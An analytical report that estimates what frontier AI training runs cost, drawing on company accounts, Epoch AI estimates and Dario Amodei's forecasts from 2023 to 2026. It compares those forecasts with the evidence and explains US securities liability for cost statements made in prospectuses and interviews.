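OpenAI has no public prospectus, and its accounts for 2025 are known through the writer Ed Zitron, whose reporting the Financial Times verified. According to Cape Fear Advisors' summary of the accounts, the company had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Its operating loss was $20.92 billion and its net loss was $60.4 billion. The gap between the two losses has much the same cause as Anthropic's.

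About half of the $34 billion, or some $17 billion, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. Other evidence about OpenAI's compute bill gives similar figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* cites reports that the bill for 2025 would exceed $15 billion, and Brockman's testimony that OpenAI would triple its spending to $50 billion implies about $17 billion. Payments to Microsoft are only a rough measure of the bill, however. They may overstate it by including a share of OpenAI's revenue as well as rent for chips, and they understate it by leaving out what OpenAI pays other providers.

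### Final runs as a share of research compute

A company's total is better evidence of what a single run cost if one knows what share of its research computing usually goes to final training runs. Denain and Wu estimated this share for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company | Period of spending | Models released | Research and development compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | April 2024–March 2025 | $5 billion | about $500 million | 9.6% |
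| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | October 2024–September 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

Companies pay for a model's training some months before they release it, so Denain and Wu compared each year of spending with the models released over the year starting one quarter later. The one-quarter lag is a rule of thumb, and it matters for companies that grow this fast. If spending triples every year, moving the window by three months changes the total by about a third.

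To calculate the cost of the final runs, the researchers estimated the training compute of each released model and converted it into dollars, using the formula and the ranges for utilization and price described earlier. When a developer released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, the researchers counted the base model's training once. In each random draw, they used the same price and utilization for all models, so errors in those two inputs don't average out across a company's models. If the true price per chip-hour was higher than they assumed, every run cost more than they estimated and the share rises.

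#### OpenAI's 9.6%

The numerator and denominator of this fraction come from different kinds of evidence, and both are uncertain. The $5 billion comes from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. These documents included projections for the last quarter of the year. The press reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI had spread the research compute cost over several years, and Epoch AI doubled the $1 billion. Without the doubling, the total is $4 billion and the share is 12%. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share 8%.

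Epoch AI also checked whether the overall spending was plausible. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024 and was losing heavily, so it must have spent well over $4 billion. That is consistent with compute costs of around $6 billion. The check is rough, but it would have caught a total wrong by a factor of three.

The $500 million for final runs depends mostly on GPT-4.5. The middle values of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the days and the price give about $390 million for that model alone. The extremes of those ranges give $130 million and $1.2 billion, or 3% to 24% of OpenAI's research compute. GPT-4o, the company's main product at the time, adds much less. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly $20 million to $90 million at 30% utilization and $2 an hour. For the video model Sora Turbo, the high estimate of compute is a hundred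 times the low one.

#### MiniMax and Z.ai

For the two Chinese companies, the spending figures are more reliable than the estimates of training compute because they come from the companies' prospectuses, which list research compute as a separate item. Anthropic's compute line doesn't separate research from other uses. The Chinese companies have also published most of their models, which makes their training compute easier to estimate.

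Even these figures are incomplete or inconsistent. Z.ai's figure covers only fees to outside computing providers, but the company also owns and leases some equipment, so its research spending was somewhat higher and the share spent on final runs somewhat lower. For MiniMax, a separate Epoch AI table lists $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu's $141 million for those nine months plus the previous quarter. If both figures count the same costs, at least one is wrong. If the nine-month figure is correct, spending over the full twelve months was higher than $141 million, and final runs took less than 22.6% of it.

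MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put its cost at $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million, and the top of that range exceeds the central estimate for all the company's final runs. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu point out that this is too low, because they removed Hailuo's training from the final runs but could not remove its experiments from the research total.

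MiniMax's share might be higher because a company behind the leaders can learn from their work which ideas are worth trying, so it should need fewer experiments per finished model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, which would be one way to save on research. But Z.ai was also behind the leaders and its share was close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive.

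Even with these caveats, final runs took a minority of the money at each company, although the companies' budgets differed more than twentyfold. Final runs probably took a larger share of the computation than of the money, because experiments leave chips idle between jobs and after failures, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations.

### From a company's total to one run

A total for a period sets a ceiling for every run within it:

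cost of a run in compute ≤ the company's compute expense while the run lasted

With an assumed share for final runs, the total also gives a rough estimate:

cost of all final runs ≈ research and development compute × final-run share

The ceiling needs almost no assumptions, but it applies only to the kind of cost that the company records. Anthropic rents nearly all of its compute. Its own capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, about a twentieth of its compute bill. The ceiling for its runs therefore covers rent but not researchers' pay or what the chips cost their owners. The ceiling can also be too low if a company spreads research costs over several years, as OpenAI reportedly did, because part of a run's cost would then appear in later accounts.

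For example, with the one-quarter lag, Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 would correspond to models released between April and September.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for any one run | Whole compute bill | $8.9 billion |
| Research compute, roughly | Less $2.4 billion cost of revenue | $6.5 billion |
| All final runs, at OpenAI's share | × 9.6% | $0.6 billion |
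| All final runs, at Z.ai's share | × 12.3% | $0.8 billion |
| All final runs, at MiniMax's share | × 22.6% | $1.5 billion |
| Largest single run, if it took four-fifths of the total | × 0.8 | $0.5–1.2 billion |

The four-fifths in the last row is GPT-4.5's approximate share of OpenAI's final runs. Anthropic may well have divided its computing more evenly, in which case its largest run cost less. The low end of the range also seems the better guess because Anthropic, like OpenAI in 2024, works at the frontier and has nobody ahead of it to copy from. But the real uncertainty is wider than the range in the table. If Anthropic's largest run took between 3% and 24% of research compute, the range that Epoch AI's inputs allow for GPT-4.5, it cost between $0.2 billion and $1.6 billion.

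Denain and Wu had hoped that Anthropic's prospectus would let them extend their comparison. The filing gives a compute total, but an independent estimate of the final runs is harder to get. Anthropic does not publish the training compute of its models, and estimates based on its remarks about cost would have the same circularity as those for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

A ceiling is a more useful check the closer a claim comes to it. The $433 million for 2023 rules out the claim that Anthropic spent half a billion dollars renting compute for a model it trained that year, whatever share of the computing went to final runs. The ceiling is no help for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If the model cost $40 million, that was about 2% of the interpolated compute bill for 2024, and a figure ten times as high would also have fitted under the ceiling. The totals can therefore reveal an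 exaggerated cost for a company's biggest run, but not an understated cost for a mid-sized one.

Anthropic's future accounts will be harder to use in this way. Under its Anthropic Direct program, the company has begun to equip data centers that partners run for it. The program's five-year leases commit it to $125.2 billion in rent. Tully reports that it will also buy some chips outright. The company will record the price of those chips as depreciation over several years, so the compute line will combine rental cost with something closer to amortized cost. A run on the company's own chips could look cheaper than the same run on rented ones, even if both used the same number of chip-hours.

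## Statements about billion-dollar runs in progress and to come

In April 2024, when Anthropic's spending on compute was still private, Amodei said models then in training would cost close to a billion dollars each. He repeated the claim in June, and in November he guessed that most of the leading companies were working at roughly that scale. He also forecast costs of several billion dollars for 2025 and more than $10 billion for 2026. Those years are now over or nearly over, so readers can check both the reports and the forecasts against outside estimates and company accounts.

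### Amodei's figures, 2023 to 2024

Amodei's series of statements begins at a live event held by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The transcript, Amodei and Midha's *Improving AI* (2023), appeared in September 2023, but the firm recorded the conversation in August, according to a16z's *AI Revolution*. The April 2024 figures come from an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars*. In June, Amodei spoke to Nicolai Tangen, and In Good Company's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024) is a machine-made transcript of that interview. The last set of figures, from November, is in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*.

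| Interview | Models that existed | Models in training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023, Anjney Midha | "about $100M, plus or minus a factor of 2" | | 2024: "on the order of $1B"; 2025: "several billion, perhaps even $10B" |
| April 2024, Ezra Klein | "of order $100 million to train, plus or minus factor two or three" | "closer in cost to $1 billion" | 2025 and 2026: "more towards $5 or $10 billion" |
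| June 2024, Nicolai Tangen | "right now, a hundred million" | "more like a billion" | "10 or a hundred billion" in 2025, 2026 or "maybe 2027" |
| November 2024, Lex Fridman | "roughly 1 billion scale, plus or minus a factor of three" | The same figure | 2025: "a few billion"; 2026: "above 10 billion" |

Later accounts made some of these statements firmer or changed what they referred to. Tangen asked whether there would be a $10 billion model the next year, and Amodei answered that training of such models could start sometime in 2025. ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?* has the models themselves appearing in 2025. It also opens by placing the rise to $100 billion "over the next decade", although the latest year Amodei mentioned was 2027. Meyer quotes Amodei as saying in August 2023 that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model", which omits the lower end of the range he gave Midha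 that month.

The November figures changed the most in retelling. Marketing AI Institute's *Inside Anthropic's AI Development* reports them as the cost of a single training run, rising from a billion dollars in 2024 to more than $10 billion in 2026. But Fridman had asked about the cost of building ever bigger data centers, and Amodei did not mention runs in his answer. He said that companies were "operating" at the billion scale, then that "those are the models", and finished with plans for $100 billion clusters by 2027.

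### Whose runs he was describing

Amodei knows what Anthropic pays for a training run, but he knows much less about what his rivals pay, and nobody knows what a run will cost in two years. His figures are therefore stronger or weaker evidence depending on which of these he is describing. He does not say what a run at Anthropic costs in any of the four interviews.

In August 2023 he began with "By all accounts" and declined to give exact numbers, so he was passing on what people in the industry believed. In November 2024 he said "I would guess" and spoke of "most of the frontier model companies". In April he told Klein about "the models that are in training now", and in June he told Tangen that "there are models in training today". He didn't say who was training them, so a listener could easily take either statement as a report from inside Anthropic.

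Anthropic's later releases suggest that Amodei meant other companies' models, or at least not the ones Anthropic was about to sell. He told Tangen that by the time the podcast aired, Anthropic would have a new model out, probably the most powerful in the world. That was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he later said cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost about the same. The remaining candidate at Anthropic is Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger model that the company had announced. In November 2024, Bloomberg reported, in a passage Willison quotes, that Anthropic had removed the reference to Opus from its website and that Amodei still planned to release the model but would not commit to a date.

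One exchange does concern a named Anthropic model. In August 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that GPT-4 and Claude 2 had cost "one hundred million dollars or something like that". Amodei replied that the order of magnitude "in very broad terms is not wrong", according to the transcript in Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. As with Altman and GPT-4, the number came from the questioner. A cost of $100 million would be nearly a quarter of the $433 million that Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2023. That is possible, but "very broad terms" would also cover $40 million. The phrase "$10 billion training runs" in the same conversation was also Patel's. Amodei himself forecast that spending on the largest models would rise by a factor of about 100, but he gave no date.

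He has also used round numbers purely as an illustration. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes him explaining the economics of the business to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. His example is a model that costs $100 million to train in 2023 and earns $200 million in 2024. He introduces it with "Let's say", so it isn't evidence of what any model cost.

### Was anyone training a billion-dollar model in 2024?

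OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the obvious candidate. Its release in February 2025 fits Amodei's remark to Klein that the costlier models would appear later in 2024 or early in 2025. But Epoch AI thinks the training run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. If so, it was under way when Amodei spoke to Tangen in June but had not begun when he spoke to Klein in April.

The final run would have cost about $390 million in rent at the middle values of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and price. Epoch AI gives each range as the 10th to 90th percentiles. If the three inputs vary independently and roughly log-normally, there is an 80% chance that the run cost between $200 million and $750 million, and about a 3% chance that it cost more than $1 billion. The gap is wider on the amortized basis, which Cottier and colleagues assumed Amodei was using. With year-old chips that cost $40,000 each when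 new, the run comes to about $210 million including electricity.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a similar answer, placing GPT-4.5 slightly below the roughly $500 million for Grok 4. The article's figure of "around $200 million" for GPT-4.5's pre-training is part of a worked illustration, not a second estimate.

xAI's Grok 3 probably cost about as much as GPT-4.5. The reported 200 million GPU-hours come to $400 million at $2 an hour. Musk announced the start of its training on 22 July 2024, after both of Amodei's statements.

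Anthropic's accounts make it very unlikely that the billion-dollar run was its own. Its compute bill for 2024, estimated by interpolation, was about $1.8 billion. A $1 billion run would have taken more than half of that, in a year when Anthropic also had to serve customers and pay for its experiments. Denain and Wu found that all of a company's final runs together took a far smaller share. The same reasoning applies to Opus, because the bill includes the training of models that Anthropic never released. A run that continued well into 2025 would fit the budget more easily, but it would have started too slowly to count as a billion-dollar run in April 2024.

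OpenAI could have afforded a billion-dollar run, which would have taken about a fifth of its research compute for the year, but the evidence points to a smaller one. Google is the main gap in the evidence because it does not disclose what its runs cost.

If the $1 billion figure meant the price of a final training run, it was about two and a half times too high for the most expensive models that outsiders can identify. The November version is safer because "plus or minus a factor of three" covers about $330 million to $3 billion, which barely includes GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. It is still doubtful that "most" leading companies were in that range. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was training around then, comes to about $74 million, and Anthropic's own released models cost less.

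### Readings that would make the billion true

Amodei may have been counting experiments and failed attempts. Multiplying GPT-4.5's $390 million by 2.2, Cottier and colleagues' median allowance for these, gives $860 million before salaries, and their full range gives $470 million to $1.6 billion. The $860 million figure fits his phrase "closer in cost to $1 billion". This reading also fits the first half of what he told Klein, because GPT-4's development cost about $172 million in rent, which is within a factor of two or three of $100 million.

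One point against this reading is that Amodei carefully distinguished the cost of one model from the cost of research in his January 2025 essay, although he was answering people who had confused the two and had less reason to be careful in a podcast. The reading also doesn't make the claim plausible if the model was Anthropic's, since developing that one model would still have used more than half of the company's compute for the year.

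The other possibility is that he meant the price of the cluster. Within days of the Tangen interview, Nesov (2024) converted the figures into hardware in a LessWrong post, *Musings on LLM Scale (Jul 2024)*, assuming that an H100 costs $40,000 with its share of the data center and rents for $2 an hour.

| | Cluster worth $1 billion | Run with $1 billion of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 25,000 | 100,000 |
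| Power | About 40 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| Price of the hardware | $1 billion | About $4 billion |
| Time to use $100 million in rent | 80 days | 20 days |
| Time to use $1 billion in rent | 2.3 years | 200 days |

Clusters of 25,000 H100s existed in mid-2024, and Nesov compared them to Meta's new ones, but he doubted that anyone yet had a single cluster of 100,000. Epoch AI's later record of the first Colossus site supports his doubt, since it shows only about 25,000 chips there in August. Several companies fitted Amodei's description if he meant the cost of the hardware, but hardly any had the hardware for such runs if he meant the cost of chip time.

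(Nesov's conversion of these sums into FLOP is about twice too high. It uses a peak speed for the H100 that applies only when the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation, a feature called sparsity. Nesov noticed that SemiAnalysis had half the figure and suspected that sparsity was the reason. The dollar amounts do not depend on it.)

The calculation also shows how both of Amodei's figures could come from a single cluster. A company that trains a model on 25,000 H100s for 80 days can say that the model cost $100 million, or that it was trained on a billion dollars of hardware. Someone who gives the training cost for last year's model and the hardware cost for this year's will report a tenfold increase, though spending may have grown little or not at all.

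Amodei's lower figure, $100 million for existing models, can't be the purchase price of the hardware, because the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million. If his higher figure were a purchase price, he would have changed measures in mid-sentence. That seems unlikely, because in April and June he gave the two figures side by side as costs of models.

In November, it seems quite likely that he meant the cost of buying the chips, not of renting them for a single run. He was answering a question about data centers, and earlier in the conversation, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that training jobs ran on "tens of thousands" of GPUs. At $40,000 each, his range of $330 million to $3 billion buys between 8,000 and 75,000 chips, which roughly matches that description. A job on 50,000 rented chips, by contrast, would have to run for about 14 months to cost $1 billion.

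### How the forecasts turned out

Amodei's figures were too high for every year as forecasts of what a final run would cost, and the error was larger the further ahead he forecast. In August 2023 he told Midha's audience that several companies would have billion-dollar models in 2024. The two most expensive runs known from that year cost about $400 million each, and neither model came out until February 2025.

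For 2025, the best estimate for the most expensive run is Epoch AI's $490 million for Grok 4. If "several billion" and "a few billion" mean at least $3 billion, Amodei's figures were at least six times too high, and his upper figure of $10 billion was twenty times too high. The highest cost consistent with xAI's publicity and the size of its cluster is $800 million, which is still well below $3 billion. Amodei lowered his figure for 2025 as the year approached, from perhaps $10 billion in the first interview to a few billion in the last.

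The forecast of more than $10 billion for 2026 looks no better. In Poleg's chart, which has data up to July, the most expensive run cost around $400 million on the amortized basis. An estimate based on Anthropic's accounts is roughly $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion for its largest run in the first half of the year. Anthropic could not have done a $10 billion run in that half, because its whole compute bill was $8.9 billion. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, probably about half of it on research, so a $10 billion run would have taken about 40% of its research compute.

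Amodei's highest figure was $100 billion, for a model he told Tangen might come by 2027. That could technically still happen, but the model would cost twice as much as all the compute OpenAI planned to buy in 2026.

The November forecasts look much better if they were not about runs.

| Year | Amodei, November 2024 | Costliest final run, by estimate | Price of a leading cluster | Anthropic's compute bill |
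|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Roughly $1 billion | About $390 million (GPT-4.5) | $5.3 billion (Colossus 1) | About $1.8 billion, interpolated |
| 2025 | A few billion | $490 million (Grok 4) | $9.1 billion (Colossus 2, by January 2026) | $7.3–7.4 billion |
| 2026 | Above $10 billion | $0.5–1.2 billion (Anthropic, from its accounts) | $35.8 billion (Colossus 2, June) | $18.8 billion in nine months |

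His three figures follow Anthropic's total compute bill more closely than anything else in the table. He may have been thinking of what a company like his would have to spend in a year, which "operating in roughly 1 billion scale" would naturally describe. But he went on to say that he was talking about models, and this reading does not fit OpenAI, which spent nearly $7 billion on compute in 2024. A good match is also easy to find after the event when there are several columns to choose from. The November figures are a fair guide to how fast spending would grow, but none of them belongs in a table of training runs.

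### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run than GPT-4.5

Amodei's forecasts assumed that companies would keep putting most of their new money into larger runs. OpenAI had done so for years. Each whole-number generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. On H100-class chips at 30% utilization and $2 an hour, that run would have cost about $1.9 billion, not far below Amodei's "few billion" for 2025.

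Epoch AI judges that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The explanation involves how developers divide compute between pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, in which they shape what it does with that knowledge. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

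Around September 2024, developers found ways to improve models by training them to reason at length before answering. Extra post-training became so useful that, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold estimate is based on limited data and depends on the test used.

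This explains how GPT-5 could be cheaper, but not why OpenAI did not spend the savings on an even better model. Epoch AI says the new methods were not ready for that scale. They needed a lot of experimentation, which costs more on a larger model, and good training problems, which take time to write. OpenAI had little time because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and some people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for customers, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

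OpenAI was short of chips as well. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the company had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed about half of them for three months to do a run of 10^27 FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $1.1 billion. Josh You called the idea "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed the chips for its users and its experiments. The Transformer and Epoch AI articles count as one piece of evidence, because Transformer's author discloses having copy-edited the Epoch AI article and relied on it.

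While the final run shrank, the cost of developing the model probably rose. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, and infers that GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch AI also notes that "training" is ambiguous when a company uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, because it is unclear whether the large model's training belongs in the smaller one's total.

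### The trend line and the billion

Outsiders expected billion-dollar runs later than Amodei, who had expected the first in 2024. Cottier and colleagues projected in 2024 that the most expensive run would pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, as they had since 2016. Another year of growth at that rate from the roughly $400 million in Poleg's chart would bring the record close to $1 billion in mid-2027. You's guess, made in late 2025, that nobody would do a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027 also suggests that year.

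The trend line has so far been more accurate than the insider's forecast, but that depends on which trend line is used. In April 2024, Meyer reported another Epoch AI projection, with a median estimate of $140 billion by 2030 for the hardware cost of training the most expensive models. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, called this "a naive extrapolation" and said that training costs were roughly tripling each year. Working backwards at that rate gives about $5 billion for 2027, five times Cottier and colleagues' figure, though part of the difference may come from counting the hardware differently.

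Epoch AI expected the pause in large runs to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training compute could not keep growing so fast for much more than a year. Once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, making it larger means making the whole run larger.

### Statements since 2025

Musk and Altman have described their unfinished projects mainly by their number of chips, as Musk did with Grok 3. In July 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring "well over 1 million GPUs" online by the end of the year. By that autumn, Josh You thought the company might already have reached that number. Epoch AI doubted that all of them would be top-end chips and thought the total might include old A100s, each of which does about a third of the work of an H100. Even if OpenAI had a million H100s, that would be little evidence of what its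 next model would cost to train. Renting all of them for a 90-day run would cost $4.3 billion, but Altman did not say what share would go to training, and by one estimate OpenAI was using 44% of its compute to serve users.

Former OpenAI staff were more direct about the size of coming runs, though they gave no prices. Bob McGrew, the company's former chief research officer, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead". The researcher Rohan Pandey argued that critics were judging too early, since data centers large enough for 100 times GPT-4's compute take time to build.

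By February 2026, the figures Amodei discussed had shifted from what a model costs to how much compute a company should order. In a second interview with Dwarkesh Patel, covered by Ma (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, he said he could not commit to $1 trillion a year of compute for 2027, because Anthropic would go bankrupt if its revenue growth came just a year later than he hoped.

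In the same interview he said, referring to what models can do, that the technology had gone "about as I expected it to go", give or take a year or two (Dwarkesh Podcast transcript). In 2024 he had told Tangen that models better than most humans at most things might arrive if spending reached $10 billion or $100 billion a model and algorithms and chips kept improving. By his own account, the abilities have arrived roughly on schedule, while the cost of a run has stayed far below the forecast. His record on capabilities is therefore no reason to trust his cost figures.

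He also told Patel that Anthropic was buying an amount of compute "comparable to what the biggest players in the game are buying", while conceding that some competitors spent more. The comparison was generous to Anthropic as a description of past spending, because its compute had cost less than half as much as OpenAI's in 2025. It has held up better as a statement about orders for future delivery. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute, about four-fifths of the quarterly average in OpenAI's plan for the year.

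## Motives and legal duties behind the figures

Two months after that interview, OpenAI gave its investors a different comparison. In a memo of 8 April 2026 with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", it put its computing capacity for 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4 (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). OpenAI expected Anthropic to reach 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and planned to reach 30 itself by 2030. Dario Amodei had accused unnamed rivals of "YOLO-ing", or betting recklessly, on data centers. OpenAI wrote that his caution now looked "less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive". Both companies were moving towards selling shares to the public (Quartz, 2026).

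OpenAI had an obvious reason to make Anthropic look small, but its estimate of Anthropic's capacity in 2025 doesn't seem too low. It puts Anthropic's capacity at 74% of OpenAI's, while the two companies' accounts suggest that Anthropic's compute cost only about 43% as much that year. Both ratios could be right, because Anthropic's spending rose steeply towards December and the capacity figures may describe the end of the year. The forecast for 2027 is weaker and may already be out of date, because OpenAI made it before Anthropic began renting Musk's Memphis clusters in May.

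### Reasons to give a high figure

High costs help a company explain why it needs money. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, gave this explanation at a Bloomberg conference on 4 June 2026, three days after Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed for a share sale. She cited "a really big upfront cost to train the models and to serve inference", and guessed that the leading developers would need capital that the public market could supply. The headline of PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026) mentions only training, though she also cited the cost of serving customers. She gave no amount, but her general point fits the size of Anthropic's compute bill.

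A high figure can also put off newcomers. Altman's "totally hopeless" answer in Delhi could have discouraged a startup or its backers, and so could Musk's claim that a company spending less than about $10 billion a year "cannot compete". Neither remark is good evidence that the speaker intended this, because Altman told the same audience to try anyway and Musk's own xAI was well below his threshold.

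Executives also use costs in policy arguments. When OpenAI briefed officials in Washington in early 2025 on the need for continued investment in infrastructure, its case was stronger if the next models were going to be expensive. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, accuses AI companies of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. His accusation concerns safety claims, but high costs could also help justify such restrictions if they persuaded officials that only a few companies can build advanced models anyway.

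A low figure can sometimes support an executive's policy argument. In an essay on export controls, Amodei disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a "few $10M's" to train, which helped him argue that DeepSeek's $6 million was not extraordinary.

### Reasons to give a low figure

Anthropic's executives have often presented the company as economical. In January 2026, when OpenAI was in the news for $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments, Daniela Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic aimed to be "as judicious with the resources that we have" as possible. She said it had always had a fraction of what its competitors had, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Criticizes Overspending by Rivals*.

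Her brother had made a similar case to investors and customers a month earlier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reports that, at a New York Times event on 3 December 2025, he suggested some companies were taking too much risk by committing hundreds of billions of dollars. He told Fortune that businesses should care about bringing in cash, "not setting cash on fire". The magazine also cited forecasts Anthropic had given investors that it would break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI.

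The contrast did not last, and by November 2026 Anthropic had committed to $895.4 billion of future spending. Quarterly revenue had grown about eightfold since the end of 2025, which made larger commitments less risky. Still, the December remarks were a very poor guide to Anthropic's future spending.

### What follows from a motive

Within five months, Anthropic's leaders said that the company had a fraction of its competitors' resources, that it was buying about as much compute as the biggest of them, and that training and serving models carried a really big upfront cost. All three statements are compatible with the accounts, because the first was about past resources, the second was about orders for later years, and the third gave no amount. The speakers could choose which true facts to mention, so they had no need to give a false number.

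Dollar figures also let executives choose what to measure. An executive raising money could quote the purchase price of the hardware, while one advertising efficiency could quote the much smaller amortized cost of the same run. Knowing the motive helps an analyst guess which measure the speaker chose, but it doesn't justify calling the number false or adjusting it by a standard amount. The motives also conflict, since investors have to believe both that models are expensive enough to require their money and that the company spends it well.

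Executives also have reasons to be accurate. They know what their company paid, and so do many of their staff, who may leave or talk to reporters. Later accounts can expose a large misstatement. The leaked projections of Anthropic's 2025 finances were close to the figures in its prospectus, although Anthropic had a strong incentive to impress the investors who received them.

The filing is better evidence of a company's total spending than of the cost of a single training run. If an executive had told an interviewer that one mid-sized model cost twice what it did, the filing would probably not have revealed the overstatement.

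### Liability in a prospectus and on a podcast

Under US law, the same false number carries very different risks depending on where it appears. The strictest rule is for the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. Lawyers call it Section 11, and its text is in the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*. Investors who bought the shares can sue if the statement, when it took effect, contained a false material fact or omitted one that it needed. (A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.)

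These investors don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can avoid liability by proving that they investigated and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. The company can't use that defence, which is why Sullivan & Cromwell's *U.S. Supreme Court Adopts Narrow Reading of Liability Under the Securities Act* describes the company's liability as strict. In 2023, the Supreme Court limited the rule to shares that the company issued under that particular filing.

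If a company understated its annual compute bill in the filing and its shares fell when investors learned the true figure, a buyer could recover the loss, measured from a price no higher than the offering price, minus any part that the company proved had another cause. Accountants are liable only for what they certified, so no auditor stands behind Anthropic's unaudited third-quarter figures. Once the filing took effect, however, the company would be as liable for those figures as for the audited ones. Until then, it can correct errors by amending the filing.

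A related provision, Section 12, covers prospectuses and oral communications. According to JD Supra, the oral communications are those that relate to a prospectus, such as a presentation to investors during the offering. A seller can defend itself by proving that it did not know of the error and could not have found it with reasonable care.

Remarks in other settings come under Rule 10b-5, a general antifraud rule. It forbids false statements of material fact and misleading omissions "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security". *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948), the rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations, is not limited to any medium, so the rule can apply to a post or a podcast. But investors who sue under it must prove that the speaker intended to deceive or was at least reckless.

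Musk's posts about Twitter led to a rare trial over such remarks. In May 2022, while backing away from his agreement to buy the company, he posted that the deal was "temporarily on hold". In March 2026 a San Francisco jury found him liable for misleading investors with that post and one other, but not for a remark on a podcast or for a wider scheme to defraud, according to OPB's *Jury finds Elon Musk misled investors during Twitter purchase* (2026). The jury still had to consider the podcast remark, so making it on a podcast did not spare him from having to defend it.

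The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on the liability of company directors, reports that one of the investors' lawyers said damages could total $2.6 billion and that Musk's side expected to appeal. It also reports that fewer than 30 of more than 7,000 such class actions since 1995 have gone to trial. In one of those trials, a jury cleared Musk over his post that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private.

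An executive's remark about the cost of a finished model would usually be a much weaker basis for a lawsuit. When Altman said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, and an investor would have struggled to show that the figure affected a purchase or sale. But cost figures can matter to investors, as the fall in Nvidia's shares during the excitement over DeepSeek suggests.

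A true figure could also mislead by omission if a company raising money presented the cost of the final training run as the cost of development. Caveats like DeepSeek's sentence about what its $5.576 million excluded lower this risk.

### Forecasts and first share sales

Forecasts about future training runs have separate legal protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company can defeat a private lawsuit over a forecast if it identified the statement as a forecast and added meaningful warnings. It can also win if the investor fails to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The protection covers written and spoken forecasts, including those about capital expenditure and product plans. The 1995 law that created this protection also created a matching one for lawsuits under the anti-fraud rule.

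The protection covers only companies that already report to the SEC, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, unless the SEC makes an exception. A private company can still rely on the judge-made "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which protects a forecast made with adequate warnings and without intent to deceive. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that the exact standard varies between courts.

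| Setting | Example | Does an investor have to prove intent or recklessness? | Protection for forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration statement for a first share sale | Anthropic's Form S-1 | No, if suing under Section 11 | Not the statutory one; adequate warnings may help |
| Interview with a private company's executive | Amodei and Tangen, 2024 | Yes | Not the statutory one; adequate warnings may help |
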